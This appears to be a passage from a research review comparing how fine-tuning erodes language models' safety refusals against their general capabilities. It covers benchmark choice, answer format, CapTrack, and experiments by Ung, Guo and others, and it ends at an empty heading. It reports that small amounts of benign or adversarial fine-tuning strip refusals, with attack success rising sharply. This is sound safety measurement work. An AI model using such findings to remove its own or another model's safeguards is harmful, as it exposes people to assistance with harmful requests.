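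These comparisons each have only two points, so they can't show how scores changed in between. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) tested intermediate checkpoints while training the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, first on 75,000 coding instructions and then on 110,000 more. The model's scores repeatedly rose and fell, in patterns that differed between tasks. A developer who tested only one checkpoint could therefore find a gain or a loss in the same ability, depending on which checkpoint they chose.

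### Instruction-following can fall while knowledge rises

Instruction-following, like refusal, comes mainly from post-training, and it can weaken during training that adds knowledge. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines tried to turn Qwen3-8B into an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. It trained the model on different mixtures of documents and general chat, using chat replies that Qwen3-8B itself generated.

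| Training | Correct answers about the documents | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, followed by distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge of them and nearly halved its IFEval score. The score fell during training for every mixture. In the runs where the learning rate decreased linearly, the score eventually stopped falling and rose slowly, but it never returned to its starting level. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still became worse at following instructions.

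The distillation stage restored most of the lost skill. The fine-tuned model wrote replies to general prompts, and the distillation stage scored each token by its probability under the original Qwen3-8B. The loss was therefore easy to repair, but the skill may not have survived in the fine-tuned model, because the original model supplied the missing behavior.

Instruction-following can decline even when the new data look harmless. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own replies and found that its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's full range of replies, so every update moves the model a little, and these changes add up. Refusals may hold up better under this kind of training. In Fraser and colleagues' control experiment, a small Llama model trained on its own answers stayed far safer than one trained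 on the original datasets, though the model and settings differed from those in the Qwen experiment.

The training method also seems to matter. In *IFDECORATOR* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with an IFEval score of 72.6% and stayed between 71.5% and 72.6% over eight rounds of DPO, a range of about six prompts out of 541. Supervised fine-tuning on selected answers from a 72-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 62.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7B model's own selected answers left it at 72.1%, which suggests that unfamiliar answers caused much of the drop. But the run with the larger model's answers also used more of the training data, 68% compared with 40%.

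### The 33-point fall across 19 models

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Eight specialized in mathematics, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. Scores for general capabilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average, while scores for the trained skills improved.

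| Models | General capability test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics | Following format rules while solving problems (MathIF) | 50.1% | 21.3% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 90.6% | 50.2% |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Coding | Questions about a passage (SQuAD2.0) | 86.1% | 62.5% |
| Coding | Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9% | 62.2% |
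| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Nutrition | Recognizing that a request is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

The average gives equal weight to 11 test results, including two for nutrition that fell by about 76 points each. Without those two, the average fall is 23.7 points, which is still large but describes the mathematics and coding models better than the full average does.

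The nutrition models were trained on meal descriptions in English. Given "Hello, world!", a model could respond with a carbohydrate estimate. Tang and colleagues tested for this problem with ordinary IFEval prompts, and the share that Qwen3-8B identified as unrelated to food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. This ability resembles refusal more than factual knowledge. Both require the model to detect that a request calls for a different kind of answer than usual, and training on a single kind of request includes no examples of this.

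MathIF measures mathematical skill and instruction-following separately by adding rules about the form of the answer to each problem. After fine-tuning, the mathematics models solved 65.0% of the problems, up from 40.6%, but followed the rules less than half as often as before. One model solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R, although the prompt asked for only lowercase letters. A test that required both the right answer and the right format would have counted this as a failure.

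Harmon and colleagues found milder declines than Tang and colleagues, partly because the two groups' tests require different things. In Tang and colleagues' tests, one 14-billion-weight Nemotron coding model lost 73.4 points on CoQA. On Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, a closely related model lost 14.9% of its answers and gained 5.8%.

Tang and colleagues reduce the decline by giving the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then writes the final reply. General capability scores come within 2.2 points of the original model's on average. This method doesn't change the fine-tuned model's weights, so the result can't show whether that model still has the abilities it stopped displaying.

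### Knowledge that survives a low score

To test whether a model still holds knowledge it no longer shows, researchers must restore the form of its answers without supplying their content. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to do this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on facts, such as birthdays and universities, about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 different people.

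Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a copy of the model for one epoch on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Learning one person's birthday can't reveal another's, so correct answers on the second half had to come from facts already stored in the weights. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100% during the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end, when accuracy without this retraining was about 20%.

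Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) connects the idea to Qi and colleagues' work on refusals, arguing that task alignment, like safety alignment, depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. This would explain why a model can lose task alignment quickly and recover it easily.

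Recall of old facts can partly return without retraining on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pre-trained a small language model on two sets of biographies, A and B, with A's answers drawn from a different part of the vocabulary than B's. They then trained it on facts about new people, with answers that overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with those of both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

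A simplified network helps explain the collapse. The network turns each question into a list of numbers called its hidden state, and the questions share some common structure. In the first phase of training:

speed of change in an old fact's hidden state ≈ −α × average error gradient on the new facts

Here α is the amount of structure that the questions share. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so their hidden states all shift together. The shift makes the model favor answers from B's part of the vocabulary over A's correct answers. But the hidden states keep nearly the same positions relative to one another, so the information needed to tell the old facts apart survives.

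The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift leaves less room for the details of individual facts. Once the network has learned the details of the new facts, the shift interferes with using them, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual old facts accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in the small language model, the collapse disappeared.

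Such a recovery may be uncommon. In an existing pre-trained model, Palit and colleagues saw it only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers. But where it does occur, testing only one checkpoint near the lowest point of the collapse would make the old facts look erased.

The company-document experiment shows a milder sign of hidden knowledge. The share of correct answers about the documents rose from 36% to 41% after the distillation stage, which included no documents. The model had probably already stored some of those answers but failed to give them.

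Zheng and colleagues also tried to recover refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to undo its safety training, and its safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography test that earlier learning survives but is hidden, because ten refusals can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in general, even if its original safety training did not survive.

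## How the choice of capability benchmark changes the comparison

After training on legal data, one Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. If the model had also lost 5% of its refusals, a comparison using MMLU-Pro or IFEval would show that only safety had declined, while one using the multilingual tests would show that safety had declined less than capability.

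The Qwen results come from CapTrack, a test suite that researchers published in March 2026 to show how further training changes a language model. It draws on 28 benchmarks, one of which measures refusals, so readers can compare the loss of refusals with many other losses in the same models.

### What CapTrack measures

CapTrack sorts its measures into three groups. The first covers what a model can do with a good prompt, such as recalling facts, solving mathematics problems or answering questions in several languages. The second covers what a model does by default, including whether it attempts a request, how much it explains and how long its answers are. The third covers how reliably it follows rules, such as producing valid structured data, calling software tools correctly or keeping to an instruction from earlier in a conversation.

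A model that stops refusing harmful requests has changed its default behavior, which is different from losing a skill such as solving equations. Many comparisons of safety with capability therefore measure a default behavior against a skill.

The researchers trained seven aligned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, half of them legal or medical and half general. They used DPO for preference optimization, with 126,000 pairs, about 40% of them legal or medical. Each run lasted one epoch. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate in Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 experiments, so these models probably declined less than they would have at a higher rate.

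None of the listed data sources consists of refusals of harmful requests. The medical preference pairs favored safe and appropriate advice, but giving such advice is a different skill from declining to help with a crime. The models therefore received no further training in refusal that could help preserve it.

The researchers measured refusals with 200 requests from HarmBench and had GPT-4o-mini classify the replies. They report every result as a percentage of the starting model's score.

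### Large and small losses in the same models

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses. The table gives changes after training on the legal mixture, averaged over the models in each family.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Instruction-following | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Keeping to instructions across a conversation | −16.6% | −10.2% |
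| Covering the main points of a good answer | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Multilingual robustness | up to −29.4% | little change |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Attempting incomplete requests | −17.5% | −54.9% |

The choice of test changes which model family appears to have declined more. Gemma lost more than twice as much as Llama on knowledge, but Llama lost more than four times as much as Gemma on instruction-following. Qwen models were more stable on most measures, losing 2.1% on instruction-following and 0.9% on coverage, but they were among the main sources of the multilingual losses. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

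Gemma's 54.9% loss is the largest figure in the table and the hardest to interpret. It means that Gemma refused incomplete requests much more often. The researchers created these requests by cutting the last 100 tokens from long passages that ended in a question, which removed the question. They counted how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. A user might find the refusals unhelpful, but declining to answer a missing question can also be sensible, and CapTrack acknowledges that such a change may reflect a more cautious default.

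This result also makes safety harder to measure. If training makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, its refusal rate on harmful requests can stay high even though it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Preference optimization did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, even when the researchers matched the amount of data, its subject matter and the training settings. It also reversed some of the damage when applied after supervised fine-tuning. Llama's decline in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of main points went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. The researchers caution that some of these gains could be superficial, since a model can improve its coverage by padding its answers.

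Other changes to training did not specifically protect the most vulnerable abilities. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones reduced the declines almost uniformly, but it also reduced the gains on legal tasks. LoRA with smaller added matrices had the same trade-off. Removing the general data from the legal mixture helped some capabilities and harmed others. Replacing the legal mixture with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3 made refusals of unsafe requests decline more, so the legal subject matter does not seem to have caused their decline.

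### One loss of refusals against three tests

After preference optimization on legal data, the Llama models' refusal score fell by 7.1%. The next table compares this decline with changes in three of CapTrack's capability measures under the same training method.

| Capability measure | Capability loss | Size of the 7.1% refusal loss in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 1.2% | 5.9 times as large |
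| Answering from a supplied passage | less than 5% | at least 1.4 times as large |
| Multilingual robustness | about 9% | 0.8 times as large |

A researcher who chose the reasoning tests would conclude that safety is far more fragile than capability. One who chose the multilingual tests would find that safety lasted slightly better. Both would be describing the same training method and the same refusal score. (The 9% figure is an example that the study does not tie to one family, but Llama and Qwen accounted for most of the multilingual losses.)

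When the Qwen models were trained with preference optimization, their refusals fell by 1.1% and their score for using software tools fell by 5.3%.

Comparing Llama's 7.1% with the 29.4% multilingual loss or Gemma's 54.9% loss on incomplete requests would be misleading. The last two figures came from supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison would mix the effect of the benchmark with that of the training method.

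The small losses are also uncertain. If a Qwen model refused all 200 harmful requests at the start, a 1.1% loss would be about two requests. When CapTrack repeated its scoring with different judge models, the measured changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, as large as the whole Qwen loss. Llama's 7.1% loss would be about 14 requests and is easier to trust. The ratio of 5.9 remains uncertain, because a one-point error in the 1.2% reasoning loss would change it to 3.2 or 36.

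### Multiple choice and free answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests tend to change less than scores on tests where the model must write an answer. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that most of the loss in its experiments came from tests with written answers, which were IFEval, coding, mathematics and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Scores on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, stayed comparatively stable. The severe losses at high learning rates followed the same pattern.

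Refusal tests require written replies, while MMLU is multiple choice. If a researcher finds that refusals fall faster than MMLU scores, some of the gap may come from this difference in format. Comparing refusals with IFEval or written mathematics, which also require written replies, would remove part of the difference in format.

Multiple-choice scores are more stable partly because an answer can depend on a single token, while a written solution gives the model many chances to go wrong. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake rises from 0.1% to 0.5% per token. The success rate on a one-token answer falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, while on a 200-token solution it falls from about 82% to 37%. Real mistakes are not independent, and a model can correct some of them, but success rates should still fall more on longer answers.

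Refusal tests fall somewhere between multiple-choice questions and long mathematics problems. The model replies in free text, but the first few tokens often decide whether it refuses. Compared with a refusal test, a long mathematics problem might therefore exaggerate capability loss, while a multiple-choice question can understate it.

CapTrack's robustness results fit this account but don't prove it. Llama lost 6.3% on a measure built from two fixed-option tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, and up to 29.4% on a multilingual measure that includes written mathematics. The tests also differ in language and subject, so we can't be sure that answer format explains the whole gap.

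### Starting scores and overlap with the training data

A test also looks stable when its score has little room to fall. WinoGrande questions have two options, so a model that starts at 75% can lose only a third of its score before it reaches chance, while a refusal rate can fall to zero. CapTrack calls any relative loss above 20% catastrophic. To reach that threshold on WinoGrande, this model would have to lose 60% of its advantage over guessing.

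Low starting scores have the opposite effect on tests without a chance floor. If a model solves 20 of the 100 problems in LiveMathBench, one of CapTrack's mathematics tests, missing one more would lower its score by 5%, compared with 1.25% for a model that solves 80. The CapTrack researchers acknowledge that, for the same fall in points, percentage changes make a model with a higher starting score look more stable.

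In their medical tests, supervised fine-tuning improved the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on PubMed Causal by 349.8%. In this test, a model assigns one of four labels to a statement from medical research. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the starting score must have been 22% or less, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The improvement may have come as much from learning to use the right labels as from learning medicine. In blind comparisons on patients' questions, a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's only 13.4% of the time.

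Training data can protect a capability by giving the model practice at it. Half of CapTrack's supervised data was general material, including coding, reasoning and questions that require several facts, and CapTrack tests all of these skills. The data gave the model no such practice at refusing. Removing the general data had mixed results, so practice alone doesn't explain which abilities survived. Still, a test of skills that appear in the new data is a poor measure of how training affects other abilities.

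Scores can also fall on a benchmark that covers the same subject as the training data. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on MATH, a test of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after training on synthetic mathematics problems. A developer who used MATH as the capability test would therefore see a large loss.

### Strict answer formats

Some low scores mean only that the scorer could not find a correct answer in the reply, and the model may still have the skill being tested. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. A plausible explanation is that the model began answering word problems in the style of an exam, either without working through them or in a form the scorer didn't accept. Medical training is unlikely to have erased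 grade-school arithmetic so completely.

How large a loss of refusals looks depends on the capability benchmark it is compared with. Even a small loss might look large compared with the change in a multiple-choice knowledge test score, but no loss could look large compared with a fall of nearly 99% on another benchmark.

Format rules, like those in the mathematics problems that Tang and colleagues used, make a test especially sensitive if a reply must also be correct to pass. For example, a model that still solves 90% of problems but follows the required format 60% of the time would pass only 54% of such a test, if the two are independent. IFEval is similar as scored in CapTrack, because a reply passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt.

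A few worked examples in the prompt can reduce format problems in capability tests, as they did for the code-trained models. Harmon and colleagues warn that this doesn't work for safety tests, because examples of refusals or harmful answers would influence whether the model refuses. If only the capability test uses worked examples, part of the measured gap between the two may come from the difference in prompts.

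Harmon and colleagues suggest using examples that show the question-and-answer format without real content. Researchers don't yet know how well this would work for refusals, where even a neutral example of a direct answer might encourage the model to comply.

### Averages that hide losses

A reported 1% drop in general capability is usually an average over several tests, and an average can stay level while individual abilities collapse. *Spectral Unforgetting* examined 14 combinations of a model and a training dataset. In 13 of them, fine-tuning lowered the score on at least one test outside the new task. Yet across individual test results, improvements outnumbered losses by 55 to 30, and the losses were concentrated in a few tests for each model.

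Some models in CapTrack had an average change near zero but large losses in robustness, default behavior or multi-turn conversations. The measures also moved largely independently. The correlation was weaker than 0.3 in 67% of pairs of measures, and the median strength was 0.21. A small loss on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

*InstructReplay* (2026) uses a score that prevents gains on one test from canceling losses on another. Its researchers take the fall on each of five tests, count any gain as zero, and average the results:

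forgetting F = (1/5) × sum over the tests of max(0, score before − score after)

They also report W, the largest single fall. Suppose five capability scores change by +10, +4, 0, −2 and −12 points, while the refusal rate falls by 6 points. The average capability change is zero, so only safety seems to decline. The fall in the refusal rate is about twice F, which is 2.8 points, but only half of W, which is 12 points.

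F and W have their own bias, because they count unlucky scores but not lucky ones. If random error gave each of the five changes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an unchanged model would have an average F of about 0.6 and W of about 1.7.

Losses and gains can also cancel within a single test. In the MATH result from *Synthesis by Design*, the model stopped solving 9.1% of the problems, but accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, so it must have started solving about 2.6% that it had previously missed. Accuracy fell by 14.1% of its original value, while the model lost 19.7% of the answers it had previously gotten right. A 17% loss of refusals would look faster than the capability decline if that decline were measured by accuracy, and slower if it were measured by lost answers.

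The researchers argue that the 9.1% figure supports their view that the model forgot mathematical knowledge. But the figures can't show whether the model lost correct answers because of missing knowledge, careless errors in its working or a change of format.

### A fairer set of tests

No single benchmark can represent general capability, so a fair comparison needs tests that separate the possible reasons for a gap between safety and capability. The most informative tests to start with would measure other default behaviors that models learn in post-training, such as following instructions, replying in the user's language and asking for a missing detail. Safety itself would seem unusually fragile if refusals declined much faster than these behaviors. If they all declined at about the same rate, the gap between refusals and knowledge would mostly reflect a difference between default behaviors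 and skills.

CapTrack allows a rough first comparison between refusals and answer length. Under preference optimization, Llama's refusals fell by 7.1%, while the largest reduction in answer length for any model family was 6.7%. The two changes are close in size, although shorter answers are not necessarily worse. This evidence is too limited to be conclusive, but it doesn't suggest that refusals were far more fragile than other default behaviors.

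The set should also test the same knowledge with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. A loss that appears only in the written answers suggests a change in how the model answers. Written answers are harder to score, but *InstructReplay* shows a workable method for newly learned facts. Three judge models compare each answer with a card listing the facts it should contain, and the answer counts as correct only if at least two judges find all the core facts supported. Researchers could apply the same method to facts that the model knew before training.

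Safety tests should include harmful requests, safe requests that look harmful, and incomplete requests. A model that refuses everything would fail the last two, which would reveal a loss of judgment that testing only harmful requests would not detect.

Researchers could reduce the problem of unequal starting scores by using the original model to choose the test items. They would run it several times on each item and keep only the harmful requests it always refuses and the questions it always answers correctly. Both scores would then start near 100%, so percentage losses would be nearly comparable. Running the original model again on the chosen items would show how many it fails by chance. Knowledge questions should require written answers to limit lucky guesses.

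Even this procedure can't make a refusal and a correct answer equally difficult. The model may have assigned some refusals only slightly more probability than compliance, and some correct answers a probability close to 1. Further training would probably change the least probable responses first. If researchers recorded the probabilities of the original responses, they could compare refusals and answers that started with similar probabilities.

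The tests should cover skills outside the new training data. Researchers should publish each test's results separately before reporting any average, including the items the model newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right. Readers could then see whether safety fell faster than every capability or only faster than the most stable one.

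## Experiments that test safety and capability in the same model

In the two most direct comparisons, safety usually fell further than capability. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders, and measured how much of the first task it forgot. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary instructions, then tested their refusals and knowledge. Both groups attribute the gap to the curvature of the loss, but the gap nearly disappears or reverses in some of their results.

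### A safety task and a capability task in both orders

Ung and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-2 7B because a chat model's refusals could have interfered with the tests. They chose three capability tasks: the easy set of ARC, with four options per question; CommonsenseQA, with everyday questions and five options; and CommonsenseQA 2.0, with statements to judge yes or no.

The three safety tasks measure different things. In ToxiGenQA, the model labels statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not toxic. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. In one question, the model reads about a neighborhood with a rich part and a poor part, then has to choose which group uses drugs. The correct answer is "Can't answer", because the text doesn't include that information. In SaFeRDialogues, the model learns to respond gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark, and a classifier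 checks whether its replies are toxic.

Each stage of training lasted 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the results are averages over three seeds. The researchers aimed for 2,261 training examples per task. Five of the datasets come close to that, but the researchers list 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues. The table shows how many percentage points performance on the first task fell, with a minus sign for a gain.

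| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost after safety training | Safety lost after capability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 9.29 | 38.05 |
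| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.37 | 13.52 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.00 | 4.36 |

Safety lost more points in all nine pairs, with an average loss of 17.9 points compared with 3.8 for capability.

Percentage points understate some of the capability losses because CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions have only two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. Training on ToxiGenQA lowered the model's CommonsenseQA 2.0 score from 61.1% to 51.8%, a loss of 84% of its original margin above chance. In the reverse training order, the model lost 92% of its margin on ToxiGenQA. With BBQ as the safety task, the margin shrank more for capability (67% on CommonsenseQA 2.0) than for safety (21% on BBQ).

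### Shared answer formats

Scores fell the most when the safety and capability tasks used the same answer format. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all have lettered options, while ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 each have two possible answers. BBQ scores fell 43 to 47 points after training on the other lettered tasks, but only 14 after CommonsenseQA 2.0. ToxiGenQA scores fell 38 points after CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 4 to 7 after the lettered tasks. When the safety task came second, scores on each capability task also fell the most after training on the safety task with the same format.

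The second stage may therefore have changed how the model chose among a particular set of answers, whether or not the task concerned safety. Ung and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between tasks could affect the results, but also suggest that a shared format helped the model keep its capabilities.

A simpler explanation for BBQ's large losses may be that training on ARC and CommonsenseQA gives the model no practice at declining to choose. Their questions always have a definite answer, while half of BBQ's training questions give too little information to choose a person or group. BBQ accuracy ended at 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA. If the test questions split evenly too, a model would score about 50% by answering the clear questions correctly and always choosing a person or group for the rest. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that accuracy was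 generally much lower on the ambiguous questions.

Scores on SaFeRDialogues, the only task with free-form replies, fell by 0.84 to 4.36 points. But its test may be too easy to pass. A model trained on it at a tenth of the usual learning rate scored 95.4%, compared with 97.5% at the usual rate. A model that had learned to reply "The best answer is A" to everything could also score well, because it would rarely write anything toxic.

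The experiment shows that a model can quickly forget a safety task it has just learned. It is weaker evidence about refusals in a chat model that has gone through several stages of alignment, because none of these tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and the starting model had no earlier safety training.

Losses also differ between demographic groups. Ung and colleagues subtract the average loss from each group's loss and call the result biased forgetting. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the model's accuracy on ToxiGenQA statements about Muslims fell by 10.1 points more than average. The same group had the largest loss after the other two capability tasks.

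Retraining on a random 5% of the safety data, or about 110 examples for ToxiGenQA and BBQ, nearly restored the original safety scores and only slightly reduced capability.

*Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that forgetting depends more on whether new data conflict with old data than on whether the old data concern safety. The study trained models on a mixture of unsafe examples and ordinary tasks, then gave them safety training. The models forgot some of both, but those larger than GPT-2 Medium forgot the unsafe examples more than the ordinary tasks, which the safety data did not directly contradict.

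### Sharpness after the first task

Ung and colleagues used an approximation to explain why some tasks lost more than others:

change in first-task loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ × ρ × (distance moved)²

This is the quadratic approximation that Springer and colleagues used, with the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss) in place of the Fisher matrix. Δθ is the parameter change from training on the second task only, and ρ is the curvature in the steepest direction.

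The researchers estimated ρ from 50 training examples per task. ρ was much higher for BBQ and ToxiGenQA than for the capability tasks, but not for SaFeRDialogues. Across the six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

The relationship is strong, but it has only six data points, and the two sharpest tasks probably account for most of it. Sharpness after the first task also can't explain why the BBQ score fell 47 points after CommonsenseQA but 14 after CommonsenseQA 2.0, since the sharpness was the same before both. How far and in which direction the weights moved must also matter.

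A higher learning rate in the second stage caused more forgetting, which is consistent with the formula if the higher rate moved the weights further. Earlier research had found that a higher rate in the first stage leads to a flatter minimum and less forgetting. This held for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but not for ToxiGenQA, possibly because the model had not finished learning ToxiGenQA at the lowest rate.

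### Refusals and knowledge after 100 and 5,000 examples

Guo and colleagues tested actual refusals in two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three versions of each: the released model and two with extra safety training, Align-256 (256 examples) and Align-10k (about 10,000 examples).

They then fully fine-tuned each version on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, with a learning rate of 0.00005. At a batch size of 20, five epochs took 25 steps on the small dataset and 1,250 on the large one. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning on each dataset, averaged over two seeds. Attack success is measured on HEx-PHI. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

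| Starting model | Attack success (%) | MMLU (%) | BoolQ (%) | ARC, easy set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2 / 75.4 / 71.2 | 68.6 / 55.0 / 28.0 | 83.7 / 75.3 / 72.6 | 82.2 / 70.4 / 55.4 |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0.0 / 85.7 / 74.8 | 66.5 / 52.5 / 30.6 | 85.5 / 73.6 / 64.6 | 79.7 / 67.6 / 56.1 |
| Llama, Align-10k | 0.0 / 59.6 / 67.6 | 63.1 / 47.2 / 27.6 | 84.7 / 69.9 / 66.5 | 72.5 / 70.0 / 57.7 |
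| Qwen, released | 7.3 / 63.6 / 57.9 | 74.3 / 69.7 / 50.6 | 85.9 / 85.2 / 77.5 | 81.7 / 74.5 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0.0 / 72.4 / 69.4 | 74.0 / 70.9 / 49.3 | 85.4 / 85.2 / 80.2 | 80.6 / 73.7 / 64.9 |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0.0 / 67.5 / 57.6 | 73.7 / 68.7 / 48.5 | 85.6 / 85.9 / 78.6 | 78.8 / 71.6 / 66.2 |

Safety collapsed in all six models after training on 100 examples, while most capability scores fell much less. Guo and colleagues call this asymmetric fragility. Both losses were much smaller with LoRA after the same number of examples.

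The gap looks different after 5,000 examples. The next table shows how much of its safety and knowledge each model had lost by then, as a share of what it started with. Safety is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, and knowledge is the MMLU score corrected for guessing.

| Starting model | Safety lost, 100 examples | MMLU lost, 100 examples | Safety lost, 5,000 examples | MMLU lost, 5,000 examples |
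|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 74% | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| Llama, Align-256 | 86% | 34% | 75% | 87% |
| Llama, Align-10k | 60% | 42% | 68% | 93% |
| Qwen, released | 61% | 9% | 55% | 48% |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 72% | 6% | 69% | 50% |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 68% | 10% | 58% | 52% |

After training on 100 examples, the Llama models had lost 1.4 to 2.5 times as large a share of their safety as of their MMLU score, and the Qwen models about 6 to 12 times as large a share. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models had lost more of their MMLU score than of their safety. The Qwen models had still lost more of their safety, but the difference was much smaller.

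If the two dataset sizes are treated as two points in one long run, refusals collapsed early and then leveled off, while knowledge kept falling. However, the two sizes were used in separate runs, and the shorter run repeated the same 100 examples five times. Damage to general ability may also have limited attack success in the longer runs.

The Llama models ended with MMLU scores close to chance but still answered 55% to 58% of the ARC questions correctly. Some of the MMLU decline may therefore come from trouble choosing a lettered option.

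Guo and colleagues also compared refusals with other recently trained skills. They trained copies of the released models on either SciQ, a set of science questions, or MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles, and then on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Test | Model | Released model | After training on the test's subject | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
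| SciQ | Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News | Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News | Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The researchers report that SciQ accuracy fell by about 10%, which matches the average of Llama's 15% loss and Qwen's 5% loss. These losses are much smaller than the loss of refusals, but SciQ is a poor example of a newly learned skill because Llama already answered 92.6% of the questions correctly before the extra training, which lowered its score. Only Qwen's news score rose substantially, by 7.3 points, and Qwen kept 5.8 of them.

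### How well the starting models were aligned

Align-256 and Align-10k had an attack success rate of 0%, which suggests that they were very well aligned, but Guo and colleagues found less reassuring results on two other tests.

| Model | StrongREJECT: harmful requests resisted | WildChat safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 44.8% | 16.0 |
| Align-10k | 90.5% | 64.2 |
| Align-10k after 100 Alpaca examples | 47.0% | 27.0 |

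Higher scores mean safer behavior on both tests. On one test, benign training removed most of what the extra safety training had added, but the model stayed slightly safer than the released version. On the other, HEx-PHI, Align-10k ended up far less safe than the released model had been before fine-tuning. The measured loss of safety therefore depends partly on which test is used.

The extra safety data paired harmful requests with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. Qi and colleagues' research suggests this kind of data mainly teaches a model how to begin its reply. In their experiments, training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made alignment more durable, but Guo and colleagues did not test such replies.

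More of the same safety data helped somewhat. After training on 100 Alpaca or Dolly examples, attack success was 5 to 26 points lower for Align-10k than for Align-256. Align-256 started out safer than the released model on HEx-PHI, but it was less safe after the same benign training in all four comparisons.

Preference optimization did not prevent the collapse either. Training a DPO-aligned Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 67.0%, and training on 5,000 raised it to 67.9%. Guo and colleagues did not align a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback themselves.

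### The curvature of refusals and knowledge

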